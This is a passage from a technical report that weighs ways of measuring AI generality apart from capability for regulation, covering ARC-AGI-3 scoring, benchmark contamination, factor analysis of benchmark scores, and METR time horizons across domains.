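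Differences between starting models may explain some of the disagreement. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training, and their scores moved in opposite directions on many untrained tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses each of its problem-solving strategies. This helps on a new task if the favoured strategies work there, and hurts if they displace the ones the task needs. In the Qwen model, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so the training may have done more than change how often the model used its common strategies.

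A transfer ratio is therefore specific to one model, training set and group of test domains, so a regulator could not treat it as a fixed property of a system. The models in these experiments are also much smaller than the most capable ones, which train on many domains at once. Only someone who can train a model can run the test, so a regulator would depend on the developer to test a closed system.

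### ARC-AGI-3

An evaluator can also give a finished system tasks designed to be unfamiliar, with no further training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched a benchmark of this kind in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games avoid language, numbers and cultural symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, geometry and simple physics.

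To test whether two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. This is a rough version of Chollet's idea of measuring novelty by program length.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the evaluator divides the number of actions a fairly efficient person needed by the number the system took, and squares the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. The evaluators stop a system at roughly five times the human number of actions, so a system that finished every level just before that limit would still score about 4%. The launch scores were all below 1%, which means the models finished very few levels.

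| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | Launch | 0.1% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100% for November, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

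The rise is good evidence that the best models can now learn new games of this kind quickly. ARC Prize tested them on private games, which the designers had deliberately made different from the public examples and harder. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be very hard to do by recalling solutions to other games.

It is less clear how much of the rise came from better transfer in general. Once the format was public, developers could have trained models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official results, but it can't inspect a closed model's training. Extensive preparation can also produce a high score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the ARC contest from an openly available model. It scored 75.56% on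 the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, although the games may have been different from those GPT-6.2 Astra played. The official test setup may also have changed since March, when the foundation said it would not use a harness, meaning software that manages a model's inputs and memory.

The gap of about 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is a separate matter, because both came from the same model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is a stronger conclusion than this difference supports. Better memory doesn't give a model the rules of a game, and ARC Prize mentions no hints about particular games in its description.

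Some harnesses include help with particular games. In ARC Prize's early tests, one hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that its designers had supplied a strategy for certain games. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score across the private set looks much more like transfer by a model that can remember what it has worked out. A regulator should consider the higher score if users could give the model similar memory, since they would not be limited to ARC Prize's standard setup.

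Success at small games may be a poor guide to success at biology or persuasion. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but thinks the main unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks. In his guidelines, Chollet says that designers should check how well a benchmark predicts performance on real tasks. For a risk tier, that would mean comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores with results on unfamiliar dangerous tasks. ARC-AGI-3 also cannot show which of two systems transfers better once both score 100%.

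### Unknown training data

Every measure of transfer depends on knowing what a system has already learned, and outsiders rarely know this. Hu and colleagues could include only models whose developers had disclosed their reinforcement learning data. Even then, the models' pretraining data may have covered the "untrained" domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* suggests that performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains because the model already had deep knowledge of these subjects. Apparent transfer may therefore partly be the recovery of earlier learning.

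A model's output sometimes shows that it has seen a type of test before. Earlier ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used this code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. A model can also be familiar with a test without giving any sign of it, so the absence of such signs doesn't show that the test is unfamiliar.

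Keeping test tasks private prevents developers from training on the exact questions. ARC-AGI-3 has 110 private games and only 25 public ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one. But private tasks can still be familiar to a model. The ARC Prize Foundation warns that a developer could generate millions of puzzles resembling the public ones, train a model on the solutions, and cover most of what a similar private set contains. Private tasks are also no longer fully secret once the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers, so the foundation uses half of its private games for commercial models and keeps the other half for a contest in which systems run offline.

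Evaluators can also write new tasks after a developer has finished training a model. The model cannot have seen those exact tasks, but it may have trained on similar ones, such as earlier algebra exams. New kinds of tasks are expensive to produce. The foundation set up its own game studio, found that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them, and had ten people try each one. A regulator would need new tasks for later models, because developers learn from every set they see.

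A regulator with legal powers could instead require confidential access to training records and look for the training material closest to each test task, as in the g-index calculation. That method works for the g-index because every task has a short reference program, but there is no equally simple way to measure the distance between a laboratory protocol and billions of pages of text. The regulator could learn from the records that a model had been trained on virology, but not how much of its success on a new virology task came from that training.

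## What factor analysis of benchmark scores shows

Researchers can also look for generality in published benchmark scores by checking whether systems that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. This requires neither new tests nor access to training records. Psychologists developed the method to study people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test usually scored well on the rest, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Spearman explained it by proposing a single general factor, *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the pattern has recurred across many sets of tests and populations, and that one dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

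The figures for language models are often higher, but that doesn't mean the models themselves are general. The reasons are easiest to see from the calculation.

### From a table of scores to a first component

The most common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of test scores that vary most across the models tested. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for four models on three benchmarks.

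| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 |

The analyst first rescales each column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark doesn't count for more just because its scores are more spread out. All three columns start with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so a score of 20 becomes −1.34 and a score of 40 becomes −0.45.

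Next, the analyst calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is 0.8 for mathematics and coding, 0.8 for mathematics and law, and 0.6 for coding and law. All three are positive, so the group has a positive manifold.

PCA then finds the weights that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible among models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always make the sum vary more. The weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation table. Here they are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 each for coding and law. Model A's score on this first component is 0.61 × (−1.34) + 0.56 × (−1.34) + 0.56 × (−0.45), or −1.82. The other models score −1.28, 1.28 and 1.82.

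These four scores have a variance of about 2.47. The three rescaled benchmarks each have a variance of 1, for a total of 3, so the first component explains 2.47/3, or 82%, of the variance. Later components capture the remaining variance, such as the difference between coding and law.

The average correlation is enough to set a minimum for this share. With K benchmarks and an average correlation of r, the first component explains at least:

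(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

In the example, r is 0.73 and the formula gives 82%. If five benchmarks had an average correlation of zero, the first component would still explain at least 20%, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Analysts therefore often compare their components with those from random data of the same size, a check called parallel analysis.

Some studies use factor analysis instead of PCA. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that PCA treats all variation as shared between benchmarks, while factor analysis allows each benchmark its own error, such as from an unusual answer format. Factor analysis therefore tends to give a lower percentage of variation explained for the same data, and results from the two methods are not directly comparable.

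### Results for language models

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%), and concluded that the models' capabilities "are not monolithic". The three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly, which they expected with so few models, but a second method designed for small samples also gave three factors with the same interpretations.

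This result is compatible with a strong general factor. Burnell and colleagues allowed the factors to correlate, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, the first component from PCA on the same data would explain at least 58% of the variance.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. They had hoped to group the benchmarks by abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, but no factor model of that kind fitted acceptably. A model with one general factor and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge did fit, and the general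 factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac interpreted the result as a sign of achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems. On that interpretation, a high score on the general factor is not evidence of transfer.

More recent estimates appear in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026), and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

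| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 33%, one of three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | PCA | Almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | PCA | About 50% |

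The choice of tests probably explains much of the range from 50% to 90%. Krakauer's five benchmarks are all text-based tests of knowledge, mathematics or code. Epoch AI's also cover understanding video, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game, and models can differ in more ways on a more varied set. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. Krumdick and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so their figure may not describe the most capable systems.

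Analysts also disagree about how many factors to keep. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including one for understanding long documents and another for social and ethical judgement. They kept factors above a fixed size and aimed to explain 85% of the variance, but they do not claim that eight is the one correct number. Krakauer points out that a size cutoff like this can keep too many factors when the sample is small. In Krumdick and colleagues' data, up to three components were larger than chance would produce, while Haznitrama and colleagues found only one.

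Smaller factors can be informative even where one factor dominates. Epoch AI's second component was of borderline statistical significance. Tests of AI agents doing office and computer tasks had positive weights on it, while tests of vision and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflects Anthropic's priorities.

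The correlations are strong enough to be useful in practice. Krumdick and colleagues fitted a statistical model with a general ability and a few narrower ones, then used it to choose informative questions for each new AI model. From the AI model's answers to only 16 questions, it predicted accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of under seven percentage points.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

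Epoch AI uses the same regularity to give each model a single score. Its analysis of Claudiness described the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as combining 39 benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score. A standard way to write such a curve is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so it can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks if other models' results link those benchmarks. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score.

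Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models have meaning. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The ECI is a capability score, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on it despite being very capable in its own domain. A regulator who relied on the index could overlook a system like the invented biology specialist. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which partly address this problem. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The gap between the two numbers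 is a rough sign of specialisation, but only in domains that have an index.

Epoch AI has also published correlations between models' ranks on pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. Epoch AI cautions that some pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common, and that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations. For example, almost any benchmark would rank GPT-2, from 2019, below a model from 2025.

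### Similar rankings do not make a system general

A general factor describes a group of systems and does not measure how general any one of them is. For example, in the three invented systems' scores for biology, coding, planning and persuasion, every pair of tests is positively correlated and the first principal component explains 77% of the variance, even though the specialist is good only at biology. The factor is strong because the broad advanced system equals or beats the other two on every test.

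On this component, the specialist scores −1.6, the small generalist −0.8 and the broad advanced system 2.4. The small generalist has the most even results of the three but comes second because a component score is a weighted sum of test results, which measures how well a system performs rather than how evenly or widely it does so.

Component scores for real models work the same way. Krakauer rescaled them so that the lowest-scoring model, Llama 2 70B Chat, got 0 and OpenAI's o1-preview got 100. GPT-4 scored 58 and GPT-4o scored 86. The weights on the five benchmarks were nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.46, so the "general intelligence" score is almost the same as an average of the rescaled benchmark scores and does not measure generality.

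A group of very general systems can also have no general factor. Suppose that ten assistants are equally good at law, coding and medicine, and that their scores differ only by chance. Because no assistant is consistently better than the others, their scores on different tests would not correlate.

Factor analysis also does not detect weaknesses that all the systems share. If the law benchmark in the four-model example had been harder and had halved every model's score, model D's results would have been 80, 60 and 40 instead of 80, 60 and 80, but the correlations and the 82% share would not have changed. A skill that every model lacks does not affect the results at all, because there is no variance to explain when every model scores zero. This is a realistic concern, since recent ability profiles show similar strengths and gaps in most AI systems.

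An analyst could measure specialisation by how far a model's results depart from what its component score predicts, which would identify a model that is unusually good at coding for its overall level. But this measure compares each model with the typical profile, so a model with the usual gaps would look balanced. To find out how general one system is, an evaluator still needs that system's results broken down by ability or difficulty. This matters in practice because one proposal for the EU would base its generality threshold on PCA.

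These studies also cover only language models that can at least attempt every kind of test. AlphaFold cannot answer a law question, so none of the tables include it. The strong correlations are therefore evidence about general-purpose language models, and a regulator can't assume they hold for the narrow systems a generality threshold is supposed to separate out.

### Why the scores rise together

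Newer models tend to do better on every benchmark, which inflates the general factor but does not fully account for it. Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark's scores by release date, then analysed how far each model fell above or below the trend. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer removed the trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% and all ten correlations remained positive. The sample had only 19 models, however, and removing the trend does not adjust for differences in size and budget between models released at the same time.

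Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. Using data on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns compared ordinary factor analysis with a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which influence the scores. The second approach fitted the data better after accounting for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. Other results suggest that size is only part of the explanation. In the study by Ilić and Gignac, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) explained 25% of the variation in the general factor. Burnell and colleagues found correlations with size of 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling.

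Size and release date help to explain which models do better, but not why a larger or newer model should improve at both law and coding. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

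The reason benchmark scores correlate matters for risk. If one ability determines performance in every domain, a developer cannot build an expert biology model that is poor at everything else, and a single capability score would reveal most dangers. If the correlation instead comes from developers' choices, it could disappear as soon as one of them put all its effort into one domain.

The evidence suggests a mixture. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) but lower language-modelling scores (−0.50), a pattern that is hard to explain with one ability. The transfer experiments in the previous section provide more direct evidence,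 because researchers changed the training themselves. Training on mathematics alone raised other scores in some models and lowered them in others.

Epoch AI also suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for correlate with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this with three psychological tests adapted for AI: puzzles about abstract patterns, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined result had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which favours the deep world. The image version of the pattern puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09, but with ten models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

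Krakauer also looked for separate abilities by subtracting the first component and examining the remaining correlations. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's leftover scores must add up to almost zero, so a high leftover score on one benchmark requires low ones on others. If the leftover scores are about equally variable, their average correlation will be about −1/4 even if they are pure noise. The pattern among the pairs may still be informative, since competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

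Benchmark scores may also correlate because developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. Krakauer notes that this overlap could produce correlations without any shared mechanism of reasoning. The explanation works better if models differ in how much of the text they learn, because text that every model has learned equally well cannot explain why some models do better than others. A model that learns more of the text learns more law, medicine and code at the same time.

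This resembles an old objection to *g* in people. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued that positive correlations can arise without any general ability if each test draws on a sample of many small processes and the samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance and each test uses a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first component would explain about 64% of the variance, similar to the published results for language models, even though no skill in the example is general.

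Factor analysis of scores cannot distinguish Thomson's account from one with a single underlying ability, because both predict the same correlations. But the two accounts have different implications for a system with gaps. On Thomson's account, a model could lack ten of the 100 skills, still score well on every test, and then fail at a task that depends on those ten.

### Whether *g* weakens as ability rises

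Spearman also reported that *g* matters less among more able people. Hernández-Orallo (2019) recounts in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that Spearman divided test-takers into two groups and found an average correlation between tests of 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal group. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One explanation is that a deficit in some central process holds back everything a person does, while people without one can differ in their particular skills. If the same were true of AI, rankings on different benchmarks would diverge as systems improved, and a single capability score would summarize the most advanced systems less well.

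Krakauer's results seem to fit this prediction. The table shows separate analyses of models from four periods, all based on the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
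| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then appeared, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a wide range of facts. But the period has only four models, too few to test for statistical significance, and Krakauer presents the result as descriptive. With so few models, random scores would also produce a large first component, and replacing one model could change its share of the variance considerably.

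The earlier part of the decline has somewhat better support. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to developers trying different designs and specialising. Parallel analysis showed that both components were larger than chance would produce, but it did not test whether the difference between them was also larger than chance would produce. The drop came before the reasoning models, so they can't have caused it.

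A narrower range of ability could produce the same decline. Suppose each test score is the sum of one general ability and random noise with a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 9 across the models, any two tests will have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the models become more alike and the variance of ability falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5, even though ability affects each score as before. The average benchmark score in Krakauer's data rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods, and scores have less room to differ as models approach the maximum on a benchmark.

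Psychologists have made the same criticism of Spearman's law. Arthur Jensen pointed out that the more able groups usually had less varied scores, which alone would weaken *g*. The tests may also have been too easy for them. When Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov gave harder problems to the more able group and easier ones to the less able group, the effect reversed, and the more able group had the higher correlations.

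Hernández-Orallo looked for the effect in two groups of AI systems and did not find it in either. The first group was 23 programs from a 2015 video-game competition, which attempted 49 games with five levels each. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and it did not clearly fall among the better programs. When Hernández-Orallo matched harder tasks to better programs, the correlation seemed to rise slightly in some results. The second group was 256 small, randomly generated programs in simple artificial worlds, where the average correlation was about 0.004.

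Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that these programs were too weak to rule out diminishing returns in much more capable systems. Their results do show that a strong general factor is not inevitable in AI, even in a competition designed to reward general game playing. A fair test on current language models would need benchmarks hard enough to separate the best of them, and far more than four models.

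## Checking whether generality and capability come apart

The first test for a generality threshold is whether generality can vary while capability stays fixed. It clearly can when a sample includes specialists, but it hardly does among the general-purpose language models whose ability profiles researchers have published.

The formulas define capability as a system's average level and generality as its evenness, but they cannot show whether the two vary separately in practice. A person's height and arm span are also different quantities, but either one closely predicts the other. If capability predicts generality that closely in the systems developers build, a second threshold would add costs without changing how systems are sorted.

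### Four checks

An evaluator who has scores for a group of systems can run four checks, in this order:

1. **Repeatability:** does a system get about the same generality score when the evaluator tests it again?
2. **Correlation with capability:** how closely does generality follow capability across the group?
3. **Variation at fixed capability:** do equally capable systems differ in generality by more than repeat tests of a single system do?
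4. **Agreement between measures:** do breadth, evenness and transfer rank the systems in the same way?

Repeatability is the first thing to check because random error can make generality look separate from capability. A generality score that was pure noise would be uncorrelated with capability and would vary among equally capable systems.

The correlation between capability and generality is quick to calculate, but it doesn't by itself show whether the two can be measured separately. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of generality among equally capable systems is 44% of that among all systems (√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44), which could be enough to matter. Measurement errors can also create a correlation. If faulty questions lower an otherwise even system's score in one domain, both its mean score (capability) and its evenness across domains (generality) fall. An evaluator can avoid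 this by calculating capability from half of the questions and generality from the other half.

A regulator has to put one measure into the rule, so it matters whether the measures agree. Evidence that evenness can be measured separately from capability does not show that breadth can.

### Repeatability

The simplest way to test repeatability is to reword the questions. Burden and colleagues recommend that the tests for their EU framework include paraphrases and small format changes. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how reliably they answer reworded versions of the same request. A model near a threshold might therefore pass a domain with one wording and fail it with another.

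Repeated runs help distinguish a real gap from bad luck. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each task six times. An agent based on GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures at that length therefore reflected real gaps, because they were on tasks it failed every time.

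Reynolds proposes a profile stability index, which correlates a system's domain scores under normal conditions with its scores under altered ones, such as added delays. An average of 0.85 or more would count as robust. The index works poorly for systems with nearly equal scores across domains, because there is little pattern for the correlation to measure. If a system scores 80, 81, 79 and 80 in four domains and then 79, 80, 81 and 80 on a retest, the correlation is −0.5, although no score has moved by more than two points. The index also does not detect overall decline, since halving every score leaves the correlation at 1. A better check for a generality threshold would be to recalculate the generality score after each change in conditions and compare how much it moves with the differences between systems.

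### Fifteen language models

The framework for the EU provides a small example for the other checks. Burden and colleagues published the arithmetic and harmonic means of 15 models across four domains. The evenness ratio introduced earlier is the harmonic mean divided by the arithmetic mean. It is 1 for a perfectly even system and 0.63 for the invented specialist.

The table shows results for eight of the models. The last column estimates the standard deviation across domains as √(A × (A − H)), where A is the arithmetic mean and H is the harmonic mean.

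| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Evenness (H/A) | Approximate standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
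| o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | 0.97 | 0.9 |

Evenness is between about 0.97 and 0.99 for 13 of the 15 models, although their average levels range from 1.6 to 5.3. The other two, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, have clearly lower evenness, and both average below level 1.

Across all 15 models, evenness has a correlation of +0.70 with the arithmetic mean. Without the two weakest models, the correlation drops to about +0.2. Evenness barely varies among the remaining 13, so this low correlation is weak evidence that evenness is separate from capability. Three models with similar capability (means between 3.63 and 3.73) have evenness scores within 0.006 of each other, and rounding in the published means could account for most of that difference.

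The two measures of evenness disagree. o1 is much more even than Babbage-002 by the ratio, but it is the least even of all 15 models by the standard deviation, because a gap that is small relative to its average is still large in absolute terms. The estimated standard deviation has a correlation of +0.73 with the mean, so more capable models look *less* even by this measure and more even by the ratio. If a regulator wrote "evenness" into a rule without giving a formula, people could dispute whether more capable models are more or less even.

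These 15 models could hardly have shown much separation between generality and capability, since all of them are general language models. The short list of domains also hides some gaps, such as in memory, which is not among the four domains for the EU. Including it would make GPT-5's evenness ratio practically zero, because GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage in the scores that Fourati analysed.

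### More than one dimension

Larger samples of models contain more variety, though less than some of the researchers who studied them conclude. Across the 4,395 models that Kearns analysed, the average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, so size explains some of the tendency for scores to rise together, but far from all of it.

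Kearns attributes the dominant factor in these scores to size because the factor disappeared from a statistical model that included size, but the model's S-shaped curve seems to have broken it up. The ordinary analysis, which assumes a straight-line relationship between ability and score, gave the dominant factor 72% of the shared variance. The three largest factors in Kearns's model had 41%, 36% and 14%, and an S-shaped model *without* size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Size also still accounts for 38% of the variation in the largest new factor and 55% in the next.

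Even if the three factors are real, they don't show that breadth varies independently of capability. The largest factor covers tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, and scores on it start to rise in fairly small models. Scores on the next, which includes detecting sarcasm and judging causes, rise later. The third includes tracking shuffled objects and appears mostly in the largest models. If models usually gain abilities in this order, a more capable model will also be broader, and a regulator could guess its breadth from its overall level.

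Kearns also used the factors to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for predictions from principal components and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. A model's abilities clearly depend on more than its size. However, the factors' advantage over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

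*ReLE* makes the stronger claim that modern models are highly specialised. It ranked 304 models under three sets of weights, which emphasised general, professional or reasoning tasks, and recorded the largest change in each model's rank. These changes averaged 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on older benchmarks. Yet 11.4 places is less than 4% of the field, and when many models have similar scores, a fraction of a point can move one past a dozen others. To show specialisation, an evaluator would need to know how far the scores moved and whether the same shifts appeared on a retest.

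The separation is much clearer when the sample includes people. In August 2026, researchers fitted a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with four axes instead of one, using results from AI models and nine groups of human test-takers. They named the axes fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks) and legacy question answering. The best models outscored every human group on science, but every group except average people outscored them on puzzles, so no single score can represent both rankings. The four-axis version also predicted results left out of the fitting much better than a single-axis version.

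The puzzle result is probably out of date. According to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks that define the puzzle axis.

The four-axis index is weaker evidence about differences between AI models. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six per test-taker, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions. One assumption was that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, which by itself would make a model's estimated abilities rise together. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

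### Time horizons by domain

Time horizons can be compared across domains because they are all measured in the time a skilled person would need. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. These horizons were doubling about as fast as those in software, but were roughly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

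A gap of fortyfold or more is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. METR had only a published overall score for many benchmarks, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Human task times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in these times could move a model's software horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors of that size, in opposite directions in two domains, could create a fivefold gap where none existed. A regulator should therefore be wary of small differences between horizons.

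The cause of the gap affects how long it is likely to last. The OSWorld paper, which describes one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. A developer might fix the clicking without making the model better at planning or reasoning. METR notes that inaccurate clicks may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying text instead of relying on images.

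These trends also show how measures of generality can diverge. Suppose a system has a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. After two years, the horizons will be 6,400 and 128 minutes. The number of domains with a horizon of at least an hour rises from one to two, so the system is broader. The ratio between the horizons is still 50, so the system is just as uneven in relative terms. The standard deviation has grown from 49 minutes to 3,136, so the system is much less even in absolute terms. If every developer's systems follow the same path, all three results can be predicted from the software horizon alone.

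METR's comparison tracked the record-setting models in each domain, and these were not always the same models. The results therefore describe the frontier of AI rather than the profile of any single system, so the comparison does not test whether generality and capability diverge.

The software figures are now much higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. An equally recent figure for computer use is harder to find, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, published in November 2026, still relies on METR's range from 2025.

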